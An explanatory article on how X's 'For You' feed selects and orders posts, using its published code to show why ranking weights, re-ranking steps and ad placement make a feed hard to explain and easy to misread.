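# The black box problem in platform recommendation: what explanations of feeds with many goals can show

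## How a platform feed chooses what to show

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a particular person. Online shops use these systems to suggest goods, and streaming services use them to suggest films. Social platforms such as X, TikTok, YouTube and Facebook use them to fill the feed, the column of posts or videos that people see when they open the app. Recommender systems are older than these platforms. *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems* (Jannach and Abdollahpouri, 2023) mentions an early example, GroupLens, a 1994 system that helped people filter information.

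Software, rather than an editor, picks the posts in a modern feed. It predicts how the person will react to each of several thousand posts, combines the predictions into a score, and then alters the result several more times before showing any posts. This makes it hard to answer the question "why am I seeing this?" both briefly and truthfully, a difficulty known as the black box problem. The problem gets worse when the system serves several aims, because a full answer would also have to name the aim that put the post there.

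### One request, from start to finish

X offers the best view of such a system. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, note that it was the first very large platform to publish its recommendation code in any detail, in 2023, with a major update in 2025. X released code for a newer version in 2026. Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* in August that this release also covers the system that filters problematic content. Most of the counts below come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one reader's account of that August code.

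Suppose a person opens the "For You" tab. The system first loads what it holds about them: the accounts they follow and the posts they have lately liked, answered or shared. With this it fetches a few thousand candidates, meaning posts that might appear and that nothing has ranked yet. As X (2026) explains in the documentation of its code, they come mainly from two places. The first is a store of recent posts by accounts the person follows. The second is a search through posts by everybody else, and here one neural network turns the person's data into a list of *n* numbers, *u*, while another turns each post into a list of the same length, *p*. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

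u · p = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + uₙpₙ

It then fetches the posts with the highest totals. No entry in either list has a label such as "likes football". Training sets the numbers so that pairing a person with a post they tend to react to gives a high total. The 2025 code was more complex at this step. Bekavac and Mayer counted about 35 sources of posts from outside the person's network, and about 1,700 candidates in all. Under any method, a post that the search misses cannot appear, even if it would have scored well later.

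The system then runs a first round of filtering. It attaches details to each candidate (its text, its author, the length of any video) and drops duplicates, old posts, the person's own posts, posts they have already seen, and posts from accounts they blocked or containing words they muted. These decisions are the easiest in the chain to explain, because a short statement such as "You muted this word" gives the complete reason.

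The remaining candidates go to the ranking model, which is trained to predict how this person will react to each of them. X's ranking model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, which the company adapted from the language model Grok-1. It takes in the person's history and the candidate posts and produces a set of predictions for each post, most of them the probability of one particular reaction. X's documentation of May 2026 lists fifteen predictions. Eleven are for welcome or neutral actions, such as liking, replying, sharing, watching a video and following the author. The other four are for "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting. The August code has about sixty, including estimates of quantity such as the number of seconds a person will spend on the post. With a few thousand candidates, the model produces upwards of a hundred thousand predictions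 each time a person opens the app.

X built the model so that candidates cannot affect one another's predictions, which makes the results reusable. The system keeps up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes, and a person who refreshes within that time may get a feed from the same pool.

Next, the scoring formula reduces each candidate's predictions to one number. It is a weighted sum:

Score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(report) + …

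The formula multiplies each prediction by a weight, *w*. Welcome reactions have positive weights and unwelcome ones have negative weights, so a post ranks lower if the person seems likely to report it. X published its weights in August 2026, and people misread them almost immediately.

Re-ranking changes the order that the formula produces, for example by lowering the second and third posts from the same author, or by spreading out similar posts. The system then checks the top 50 posts against rules on spam, violence and the like. The feed needs only 35, but some posts will fail the check, and the extras fill the gaps.

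Advertisements go in last, along with suggestions of accounts to follow and similar inserts. Bekavac and Mayer counted about twenty kinds of these inserts in the 2025 code. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code can also move ordinary posts so that each advertisement appears only beside material that is safe for the advertiser's brand. The feed on the screen can therefore differ from the order that the ranking stage produced, for reasons unrelated to the reader's tastes.

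All these figures will become outdated. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, counted 211 files in a release from early December 2026. Since that release, the system has looked up labels for the top 200 posts to find those that fish for replies. The sequence of stages has changed less than any of the figures, and the 2025 code already fetched, ranked, filtered and mixed posts in much the same way.

### Whose objectives a feed serves

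An objective is something the platform wants more or less of, such as replies, return visits, revenue or complaints. The predictions in the scoring formula are only indirectly related to objectives. A platform may predict replies because it can count them, and hope that people who reply are satisfied and will come back. Replies are then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the platform really wants.

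For decades most researchers in the field worked on one objective, the accuracy with which a system predicts what is relevant to a person. Jannach and Abdollahpouri show why that falls short with the case of a Star Wars lover who gets a recommendation for the latest Star Wars film. The prediction is almost perfectly accurate and almost worthless, since the fan knows about the film already. They define a multi-objective recommender system as one that its makers design to "jointly optimize or balance more than one optimization goal", and they sort the goals into five kinds:

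- the quality of the recommendations, which includes variety and novelty as well as relevance;
- the interests of different stakeholders;
- the time horizon, short or long;
- the experience of using the interface, for instance how many options to show at once;
- engineering, where a more accurate model may not repay its cost. Netflix held a public contest for a better algorithm and never put the winning entry into service.

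The second kind complicates an explanation the most. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022), an earlier version of the survey, uses the example of a hotel booking site that has to balance the interests of three parties in a single list of ten hotels. The guest wants a suitable room at a fair price. Hotel owners want as many likely guests as possible to see their rooms. The site makes its money from commission, so it gains a little by recommending slightly more expensive hotels, but it must also give every hotel enough exposure, or the owners will leave.

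Several groups want different things from a social feed, and X's August code reflects some of their aims. Users want posts worth their time. Creators want an audience, and the system can boost a little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers. Advertisers want their advertisements to appear beside suitable posts. The company wants revenue and wants users to keep returning. Legislators and regulators want the platform to obey the law and do less harm. One filter removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian electoral law, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges the largest platforms to assess the risks that their recommender systems create. Only some of these aims enter through the weights in the scoring formula. Others act through filters, re-ranking or the placement of advertisements, so a person who studied only the formula would miss them.

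A party's short-term and long-term goals can also conflict. Discounted hotel rooms sell quickly but may be bad for profit. Clickbait headlines raise clicks in the short term, but Jannach points out that readers disappointed by the articles may stop trusting the recommendations. A music service can avoid skips by playing familiar songs, but a listener who never discovers anything new may cancel the subscription. Platforms know this, but long-term outcomes are hard to optimize for. Netflix treats the share of customers who stay as a main measure of success, but has found it difficult to trace changes in that share to changes in the recommender, partly because the share is already high and a test needs a very large number of users. Clicks and replies arrive within seconds, which partly explains why so many of the predictions concern them.

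Objectives do not always conflict. Jannach and Abdollahpouri cite a simulation based on real test data in which fairer treatment of suppliers appeared to go together with higher user satisfaction. They also complain that most research measures such trade-offs on old data, without live users. Whether two objectives conflict on a given platform is thus an empirical question, and usually only the company has the data needed to answer it.

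The survey sorts objectives by the kind of trade-off a designer faces. In *Recommendation Power* (2026), Franck and Peitz, a lawyer and an economist at the University of Mannheim, instead examine what the platform stands to gain. They start from a benchmark of independent advice, which is roughly what an adviser with no stake in the outcome would recommend. They then list fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform to depart from it.

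| Group in Franck and Peitz | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Independent advice |
| Immediate value capture | Earning from third-party transactions; earning from the platform's own offers; extracting surplus from users; sponsored recommendation; generating advertising inventory; learning preferences |
| Future value creation | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; ecosystem dependence; preserving the gateway |
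| Influence, welfare and integrity | Third-party persuasion; ideological and social influence; welfare and public interest; platform integrity and safety |

Advertising inventory is the ad space a platform has to sell, and a feed that keeps people scrolling creates more of it. Learning preferences means showing a person a post partly to find out how they will react. Preserving the gateway means protecting the platform's position as the route by which businesses reach customers, both from rivals and from businesses and customers dealing with each other directly. The scheme covers shops and app stores as well as social media, so a few entries, such as earning from transactions, fit a marketplace better than a feed of posts.

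The benchmark is independent advice, not an unsorted list of everything. In a companion paper, *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) reject comparison with an unsorted list because selection and ordering are part of what people come to a platform for. Departures from the benchmark are not always abuses. The fifteen include public welfare and safety, and a platform that buries a dangerous video a viewer would have enjoyed also departs from independent advice. The taxonomy lists possible purposes of a system, but it can't show which one applies in a particular case, and one design choice often fits several. For example, X may promote a post by an unknown author to help a newcomer, to learn who likes the post, or to keep creators from moving to a competitor, and the feed would look the same in all three cases.

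### Three sources of opacity

A black box is a device whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they can't. There are different causes of this opacity, and each calls for a different remedy. *How the machine ‘thinks’* (Burrell, 2016), a paper on systems such as spam filters, credit scoring and search engines, separates three causes, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) labels intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity.

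Opacity is intentional when a company keeps secret how its system works. The company may want to protect trade secrets, but sometimes it has a better reason, which is that spammers who knew the exact moderation rules could evade them. In X's 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found thirty ranking weights with a default value of zero, and the release did not include the real values. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity only for the parts of the system that the company discloses.

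A feed can also be opaque because its audience lacks technical knowledge. The 2025 release contained roughly 615,000 lines of code, mostly in Scala and Java. Publishing it changed little directly for people who cannot program, because they still depend on a researcher, journalist or hobbyist to read it correctly for them. They benefit from teaching and good intermediaries rather than from more code.

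The last source of opacity is complexity, which makes the system hard to understand even for its engineers. Burrell traces it to the nature of machine learning and the scale at which useful systems run. X's feed is a clear example. The company says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb, and uses the transformer to estimate relevance from each person's history. An engineer can point to the line of code for a hand-written rule that favours posts with pictures, but a tendency learned in training is spread across a great many numerical parameters, none of which means much alone.

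An expert quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argued that Elon Musk, X's owner, does not need to have a right-wing slant programmed into the feed, because it is enough that the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The mechanism is plausible, since a model that learns from reactions will tend to favour whatever draws them, even if nobody programs it to. But the argument only shows how a slant could arise, and establishing that it did arise this way would require measuring the feed.

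Engineers can follow any single number through the arithmetic. They can also run an A/B test, which gives two versions of the feed to two random groups of users, to learn what a change does on average. But they generally cannot give a true explanation, short enough for a person to take in, of why a particular user's history and a particular post together yielded a three per cent chance of a reply. A simple account leaves out part of what happened, and the complete account is the model itself. That is why complexity is the hardest of the three to deal with. If a company published everything, including every trained parameter, it would remove only the secrecy, and outsiders with the necessary skills would be in the same position as its own engineers.

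## From many predictions to one score: why published weights mislead

The scoring formula looks like the one part of the feed that escapes this complexity, since it only adds up the weighted predictions:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each *p* is a prediction and each *w* its weight. Anyone can check the sum by hand, and the formula is the obvious place to look for the company's preferences. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that predicting reactions is a forecasting task, while setting the worth of each reaction is "a judgment made by the platform".

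X put its working weights online on 13 August 2026. The table combines figures from two sources. Antipov (2026) reported some of them for the Russian site SecurityLab in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), from Foreground Digital's marketing blog, gives a fuller list.

| Prediction | Weight |
|---|---|
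| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote | 5 |
| Sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Ordinary share | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an outside link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| Visiting the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
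| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

### One report and 468 likes

People on X divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On the day of the release, Malk wrote in a ten-post thread, *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, that "One report can destroy your entire post." The trade press took the numbers the same way. Social Media Today repeated a Business Insider reporter's interpretation that a copied link is "worth around 20 points" and a reply about five. According to Antipov, the claim about reports had spread far enough by 14 August that X's developers added a note to the code to correct it.

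Each term in the formula uses the probability that one particular viewer will do something, such as like or report the post, and X calculates a separate score for every viewer. It is therefore a mistake to read the weights as points added or subtracted for each like or report the post has already received. A viewer can like a post only once, so the like term can never exceed 0.5, and the other 467 likes are not in the sum.

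Some rankings do count actions. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated several simple recommenders in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*. One of them orders posts by a weighted tally of the reactions and comments they have collected so far. "Points per action" would describe that rule correctly. Unlike X's formula, it gives everybody the same order. In the simulation, early reactions predicted later exposure almost perfectly, even though the simulated users reacted at random.

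X's report weight is large because reports are rare. According to Antipov, the developers noted that a report is, on average, less than a thousandth as likely as a like. If the average like probability is *p*, the average like term is 0.5*p*. The average report term is less than 234 × *p*/1,000, or 0.234*p*, in size, which is less than half the like term. With a weight of −0.5, the average report term would be less than a thousandth the size of the like term, and reports would have practically no effect on the order.

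The figure 468 is correctly read as the ratio of two probabilities: the terms for a like and a report cancel when the like is 468 times as probable as the report. If a viewer has a one in twenty chance of liking a post, a chance of about one in 9,400 that they will report it is enough to offset the like term.

The correction matters to people who fear that a hostile group could bury a post by reporting it together, because the formula subtracts nothing for each report received. According to Antipov's summary of X's code comments, a reaction mainly affects what people with similar behaviour see, and a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed. Members of a chat group who open a link and report the post should therefore have less effect than they hope. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rightly limits this reassurance to the formula, since coordinated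 reports could still influence moderation or the model's training.

People had read weights this way before. When Twitter, as X was then called, published an earlier set in 2023, *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, described a like as worth half a retweet and a reply as worth 27 retweets. The reply figure was also a slip. The weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, so a reply had 27 times the weight of a like but 13.5 times that of a retweet. Even careful readers fall back into counting reactions. Foreground Digital first explains that the system predicts reactions and does not tally them, but a few paragraphs later warns that one report, one mute or one "not interested" "outweighs a big pile of likes".

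### Two posts compared

Suppose the system must rank two posts, A and B, for the same reader. The probabilities below are invented, the weights are X's from August, and the example leaves out every other prediction.

| Prediction | Weight | Probability, A | Term, A | Probability, B | Term, B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0250 | 0.05 | 0.0250 | 0 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | 0.0200 | 0.006 | 0.0300 | +0.0100 |
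| Copied link | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.0100 | 0.0002 | 0.0040 | −0.0060 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00002 | −0.0047 | 0.00002 | −0.0047 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0503** | | **0.0543** | **+0.0040** |

B ranks first. Likes are the largest term in A's score and make up half of it, so a notice that broke down the score would list them first. But likes don't affect the order, because the reader is equally likely to like either post. X could raise the like weight from 0.5 to 500 and B would still lead by 0.0040. The report weight is the largest number in the table, and it doesn't affect the order either.

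B ranks above A because the reader is slightly more likely to reply to it, which adds 0.0100 to its score relative to A, while being slightly less likely to copy its link subtracts only 0.0060. This fully explains why B beats A under this formula, but it applies only to this pair. Against a third post with a lower chance of a like, likes might decide the order, so the answer to "why is this post here?" depends on which displaced post it is compared with.

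### Exchange rates

The ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their predictions. A reply has ten times the weight of a like, so a rise of one percentage point in the reply probability adds as much to the score as a rise of ten percentage points in the like probability. Li and Gao call this property engagement fungibility. A higher like probability can fully offset a low reply probability at this same rate, even when the reply probability is close to zero.

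This is information about the system that outsiders rarely get, but the rate applies to the model's predictions, which may be wrong. If the model predicted twice as many replies as people write, replies would in effect count double.

The rate also varies between posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a bonus of 15 on the reply weight for original posts when the viewer and the poster follow each other. For those posts, a point of reply probability adds as much to the score as forty points of like probability, instead of ten. Mick also found that the December code describes a rule that ignores predicted replies for posts labelled as fishing for them. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule is in force.

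An exchange rate also doesn't show what X values. Foreground Digital reports that, according to a comment above the weights, they reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it, but a reader sees only the combined number. The weight of 20 for a copied link could mean that X highly values private sharing, or that people rarely copy links and the number has to be large to have any effect. Nobody can separate the two factors without knowing how often people take each action.

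The weight for "not interested" shows how this frustrates interpretation. Mick tracked it from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and finally −55.72 in early December, and reported the last change as a rise in its cost. Over the same months the like weight went from 0.5 to 0.708. Measured in likes, "not interested" therefore became cheaper between August and December, falling from 86.4 to 78.7. Measured against a share by direct message, whose weight stayed at 5, it became dearer, rising from 8.6 to 11.1. (The notorious 468, with the report weight still at −234, had by then become about 330.)

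The first two increases are exactly ten per cent each, which looks more like deliberate tuning than a recalculation from new frequencies. But we can't tell from the numbers whether the engineers wanted to make complaints count for more, or had noticed that people were tapping the button less and wanted to keep its effect the same.

### Weight and influence

When people ask which reactions matter most, they usually want to know what moves posts up and down. A prediction can do that only if it differs from one candidate to the next. The size of its effect depends on how far the weighted term varies, which is the weight times the spread of the prediction:

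spread of term = |w| × spread of p

The standard deviation measures spread and is roughly the typical distance from the average. Suppose, again with invented figures, that across the candidates for one person the standard deviation is 0.02 for like probabilities and 0.00001 for report probabilities. Multiplying each by its weight gives a spread of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 for the like term and 234 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0023 for the report term. The report term therefore has less than a quarter of the like term's spread, even though its weight is 468 times as large.

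The effect of a weight also depends on the unit of the prediction it multiplies. Time spent on a post has the smallest nonzero weight in the table, but the model predicts it in seconds, which can run well above one, rather than as a probability. Ten predicted seconds would add 0.04, more than the likes add to post A. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against treating such sums as real exchange rates, because the contribution in practice depends on how the model scales its predictions. Readers therefore can't tell from the weight alone whether viewing time is a trivial or a dominant part of the score.

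Predictions also move together, and this makes influence harder still to assign. One way to divide it up starts from the variance of the score, the square of its standard deviation. With *t* for a weighted term, so that t₁ = w₁p₁, the variance splits exactly into one part for each term:

Var(S) = Cov(t₁, S) + Cov(t₂, S) + … + Cov(tₙ, S)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Each part includes the term's own variance plus its covariance with every other term. A term's part is therefore larger than its variance alone would make it if the term tends to move with the others, and smaller if it tends to move against them.

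The part can even be negative. For example, posts about politics might draw both more replies and more reports. Suppose a political post has a reply probability of 0.010 and a report probability of 0.0001, while a gardening post has 0.004 and 0.00002. Relative to the gardening post, the political post gains 0.030 from replies and loses 0.0187 from reports, so it scores 0.0113 higher even though the reader is five times as likely to report it. If most candidates followed this pattern, the posts at the top of the feed would be more likely than average to draw reports, although someone who read only the weights, including the −234 for reports, would predict the opposite.

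A zero weight can be misread in the same way. The August formula gives visits to the author's profile a weight of zero. But a person who is likely to visit a profile may also be likely to follow the author, and following has a weight of 4, so posts that attract profile visits could still score well.

All these spreads and covariances are calculated over one person's candidate posts at one moment. Someone who never replies to anything will have reply probabilities near zero for every post, so replies will hardly affect their feed. For someone who argues often, predicted replies may determine most of the feed's order. X uses the same published weight for both people, so "X's feed favours replies" can describe the formula accurately and still describe poorly what orders a given feed.

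The same caution applies to advice drawn from weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 release, arguing that users could improve their feeds by telling the system what they did not want. That may be so, but it also depends on how far a few taps on "not interested" shift the model's predictions for similar posts, which the weights do not show.

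### Reading the weights back from a feed

Most platforms do not publish their weights. Someone who tries to infer them from the order in which posts appear can learn at most the ratios between them, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every score by that number and leaves the order unchanged.

It reveals very little about those. Suppose that an outsider somehow knows all the predictions for posts A and B and sees B on top. The like and report terms are equal and drop out, which leaves

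0.002 × w(reply) > 0.0003 × w(copied link)

So the weight for a copied link is less than 6.7 times the weight for a reply. X's actual ratio is 4, but a ratio of 6 or a weight of zero for copied links would produce the same order. A feed of 35 posts gives 34 comparisons between neighbours, which imply all the others, but the August formula has about sixty weights. An outsider could collect more feeds to narrow the range, but would normally have to do so without seeing the predictions.

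Li and Gao prove that the ratios are recoverable in principle. If someone could observe how a rule of this kind orders every possible combination of predictions, only one set of weights would fit, apart from rescaling. Real posts do not supply every combination, however, because reactions tend to go together. In the extreme case, people are always exactly a tenth as likely to reply to a post as to like it. The like and reply terms then add up to

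(w(like) + w(reply)/10) × p(like)

With X's weights, the bracket comes to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A platform would get the same scores if it gave likes a weight of 1 and ignored replies, or if it gave replies a weight of 10 and ignored likes. Users of these last two platforms would see identical feeds, even if one company announced that it rewards popularity and the other that it rewards conversation.

Real predictions are less tightly linked, and Li and Gao provide some evidence on how much the weights can still change without changing the order much. They rebuilt the 2023 scoring stage with a small ranking model, trained on posts about the 2024 US election, that predicts replies, reposts, likes and quotes. They then tried 2,083 ways of dividing the weight among the four and compared each resulting order with the order under the 2023 weights. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is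 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was at least 0.95 for 1,489 of the weightings, or 71 per cent, and at least 0.90 for 93 per cent.

The simulation also tested X's new weights, which ranked posts in almost the same order as the old ones (correlation 0.995). Between 2023 and August 2026 the reply weight fell from 13.5 to 5, so a reply counted as much as 10 likes instead of 27. Someone comparing only the two lists of weights would have reported a sharp turn away from conversation.

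The simulation shows that large differences in weights can leave the order of posts almost unchanged when the predictions are correlated. An outsider who found two feeds in nearly the same order therefore could not conclude that the platform had used similar weights. X's change may still have affected real feeds. The simulated model has four predictions where X has about sixty, and none of the four is a complaint, so it provides no evidence about the report or mute weights. A correlation across thousands of posts can also hide changes among the few dozen that a person sees.

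### What no choice of weights can reach

So far the weights have been a poor guide to what the platform is doing. The weighted sum also restricts what the platform can do, and the restriction is easiest to see with objectives in place of predictions. Suppose that a company cares about replies and about how satisfied people are, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and can choose among four feeds for a given person:

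| Feed | Replies | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Heated | 10 | 1 |
| Calm | 1 | 10 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 |
| Dull | 3 | 3 |

Choosing the dull feed is a mistake because the mixed feed is better on both replies and satisfaction. No feed beats any of the other three on both. Moving from the mixed feed to the heated one increases replies but lowers satisfaction, and moving to the calm one does the reverse. These three feeds form the Pareto front, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, which is the set of outcomes where improving one objective means worsening another. Jannach lists methods based on this idea among the ways to balance competing goals in recommendation.

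If both weights are positive, a weighted sum always picks a feed on the front, because a feed that was better on one count and no worse on the other would have scored higher. But it cannot pick every feed on the front. Give replies a weight of *w* and satisfaction a weight of 1 − *w*. The scores are then:

- heated: 10w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 9w
- calm: 1w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w
- mixed: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

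For any value of *w*, the heated and calm scores average 5.5, so at least one of them is 5.5 or more. The mixed feed always scores 4, so it never wins. On a graph with replies along one axis and satisfaction along the other, the mixed feed lies below the straight line that joins the heated feed to the calm one. Maximising a weighted sum never selects a feed below such a line, so a company that wanted the mixed feed could not get it by adjusting its weights.

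The company could beat the mixed feed on both objectives by showing the heated feed on half of all visits and the calm feed on the other half, for an average of 5.5 on each. If only long-run averages matter, the mixed feed is then no longer on the Pareto front. But the company may still prefer the mixed feed if it wants every visit to be tolerable. The weights also can't produce the alternation by themselves. The two feeds tie at exactly *w* = 0.5, but the calm feed always wins at 0.49, with replies at 1, and the heated feed always wins at 0.51, with replies at 10.

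If the mixed feed is improved to score 8 on both counts, it wins whenever *w* lies between 2/9 and 7/9, so the company could more than triple the weight on replies without changing which feed wins. Whether a small change in the weights affects the result therefore depends on which feeds are available. A published weight gives the rate at which a platform would trade one objective for another, but how much of each it ends up with depends on the shape of the front, which X has not published and may not know.

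X's formula is one step further removed from objectives such as satisfaction, because it weights predicted reactions. If no set of weights produces the outcome a designer wants, the designer has to change the form of the rule or reorder the results afterwards. Jannach describes re-ranking as probably the most common technique for balancing recommendation quality against goals such as variety, and X also adjusts its scores after adding up the weighted predictions.

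Li and Gao tested a change of form in their simulation, aiming to move exposure away from posts linking to websites with a poor record for accuracy. Of the 2,083 reweightings, 74 per cent shifted exposure towards those websites instead. Raising the weight on replies and quotes might have been expected to help, because replies made up a smaller share of reactions to these posts than to posts linking to mainstream news (33 per cent against 46 per cent among posts with the same total engagement). Setting the weights for likes and reposts to zero helped only a little.

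Their alternative keeps every weight but multiplies the whole sum by a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks when the predicted replies and quotes fall below a threshold. Likes then cannot fully replace replies, so the exchange rate between the two is no longer fixed. The best reweighting achieved three quarters of the gate's effect, and only by putting all the weight on quotes. The best one that kept the order close to the original achieved a quarter of the effect.

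At a strict setting, the gate itself cut the unreliable sources' share of exposure by only about eight per cent and did not change the top tenth of posts. These results come from a simulation in which only about two per cent of posts had a reliability rating, so they cannot be used to predict what would happen on X. But the design shows that a platform could change which sources its feed favours without changing any of its weights.

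## Why the whole system has no single goal that can be stated

Changing the form of the scoring formula is only one way to change a feed without changing its weights. X's August code adjusts the weighted sum in up to five further steps, then moves posts again to make room for advertisements. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists the steps in the order they run.

| Step | Effect | Depends on the other candidates? |
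|---|---|---|
| Negative scores | Squeezes every score below zero into a thin band just above zero | No |
| Little-seen posts | Lifts one eligible post to about the score found at slots 15 and 16 | Yes |
| Repeated authors | Multiplies an author's best post by 1, the next by 0.625, then 0.4375, 0.344 and so on, down towards 0.25 | Yes |
| Accounts not followed | Multiplies the score by 0.75 | No |
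| Variety | Picks a varied set from roughly the top 150 | Yes |

### What the adjustments do to a score

The first step looks like housekeeping, but the later discounts would misfire without it. Multiplying −0.04 by 0.75 gives −0.03, which is a higher score, so a discount would promote the worst posts. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, gives the rule from the May version of the code. A negative score *S* becomes

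(S + N) / T × c

where *N* is the total size of the negative weights, *T* the total for all the weights and *c* a constant. Scores of zero or more simply have *c* added. Bad posts keep their order among themselves and stay below all the others.

The lift for little-seen posts depends on little of what the formula has calculated. In August, a post qualified if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and it had fewer than 1,000 views. Antipov also reports an age limit of 24 hours. By December, according to Mick, the limit was 50,000 followers, the lift lasted for a post's first two hours or 200 views, and it applied only for people who read the post's language. A post in slot 16 may be there because X is testing it, in which case its new score comes from the posts ranked around that slot.

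The multiplier for repeated authors follows a formula that Bessi also gives:

multiplier = (1 − f) × dᵏ + f

Here *k* is the number of higher-scoring posts by the same author, *d* is the decay rate (0.5 in August) and *f* is the floor (0.25). For an author's second post, this gives 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.625. That post has to score 1.6 times as high as another author's first post to rank equally with it.

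The discount for accounts the reader does not follow can reverse the earlier ranking of posts A and B. B ranked higher, with a score of 0.0543 to A's 0.0503, because the reader was slightly more likely to reply to it. If the reader follows A's author but not B's, B's score falls to 0.75 × 0.0543 = 0.0407, and A ranks higher. (The constant *c*, which the example leaves out, would not change this.) The reader is still more likely to reply to B, but that no longer explains the order. If the reader follows both authors, and B's author has another post with a higher score, B's score falls to about 0.034, and B again ranks below A because of a post that was not part of the comparison.

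Even "you don't follow this account" would sometimes wrongly explain the discount, because the same 0.75 applies to replies and reposts from accounts the reader does follow. The number also doesn't show why X applies the discount. X may want to protect the link between creators and their followers, or its engineers may have found that the model overrates posts by strangers.

Guesses about such reasons can go badly wrong. Bessi found a separate multiplier for strangers' posts in new users' feeds and inferred that it favoured those posts, because newcomers follow too few accounts to fill a feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports a value of 0.00001 for new viewers in the August code, which would remove almost all strangers' posts. The setting was also switched off by default.

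### Posts chosen as a set

The variety step uses a determinantal point process, a rule from probability theory that favours sets whose members are unlike one another. It starts from a table of similarities between posts, in which each post has a similarity of 1 with itself. For two posts with similarity *s*, the determinant of that table is

1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s²

This is 0 for two identical posts and 1 for two unrelated ones. A common way to balance variety against quality is to choose the pair with the highest value of

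θ × (sum of scores) + (1 − θ) × ln(1 − s²)

The setting *θ* ranges from 0 to 1. At 1 only the scores count, and lower values give more weight to variety. X's setting in August was 0.65. In the code that Bessi read, a separate service performs this step, so X's exact formula may differ.

Suppose a feed has room for two of three posts. C and D are about the same football match, and E is about gardening. Their invented scores are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7.

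| Pair | Sum of scores | Similarity | 1 − s² | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| C and E | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| D and E | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

C and E are selected, and D is left out although it scored higher than E. If C were not in the pool, D would be in the feed, even if D, the reader and the weights stayed the same. With more posts, the determinant covers the whole table, and a post can lose its place because it partly resembles ten others, none of which would have displaced it alone.

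Antipov describes this step as keeping similar posts from appearing next to each other. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives a more detailed account, in which the step determines which posts stay and the system then puts those posts back in order of score.

The later steps thus let candidates affect each other again, which X had prevented in its ranking model. Another rule keeps only the highest-scoring branch of a conversation. A complete explanation of why D is missing therefore has to mention C, which the reader may never have seen. The safety check comes after the variety step, so C could push D out and then fail the check itself.

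Advertisements add another kind of dependence. In the May code, Bessi found two programs for placing them. One leaves the order of posts alone and looks for gaps between two safe posts. The other, which *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes as the default in August, rearranges the feed. If an advertisement is due after the first post and the second post has a medium-risk label, this program puts the advertisement between the first and third posts and moves the second further down.

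A harmless post that quotes a medium-risk one is also labelled medium-risk. If the system can't retrieve a quoted post's labels, it assumes medium risk, so a failed database lookup can move the quoting post down the feed. The failed lookup would then be the true explanation of the post's position, and the only goal involved would be the general one of keeping advertisers comfortable.

### What the experiments select for

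Someone also has to choose 0.75, 0.65 and all the weights. Engineers at large platforms usually choose such settings by A/B test. They might try reply weights of 5 and 6 for a few weeks, then compare how many people came back, how long they stayed, how much revenue they brought in and how often they complained.

This creates two levels of optimisation. For each reader, the feed orders posts by the adjusted weighted sum. Over many weeks, the company picks the weights that do best on some other measure, *J*.

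Suppose *J* is the share of people who return within a week, and tests put it at 61.0 per cent with a reply weight of 4, 61.3 per cent with 5 and 61.1 per cent with 6. The company chooses 5 because it gives the highest *J*, but *J* itself does not appear in the formula. A company that cared only about return visits would publish the same weight as one that prized conversation.

Platforms usually judge a change by several measures, and these conflict. If a change raises return visits by 0.2 per cent and reports by 3 per cent, somebody has to decide whether to keep it. That decision gives reports a certain weight relative to return visits. The weight isn't written in the code, and a different manager might choose another one a month later.

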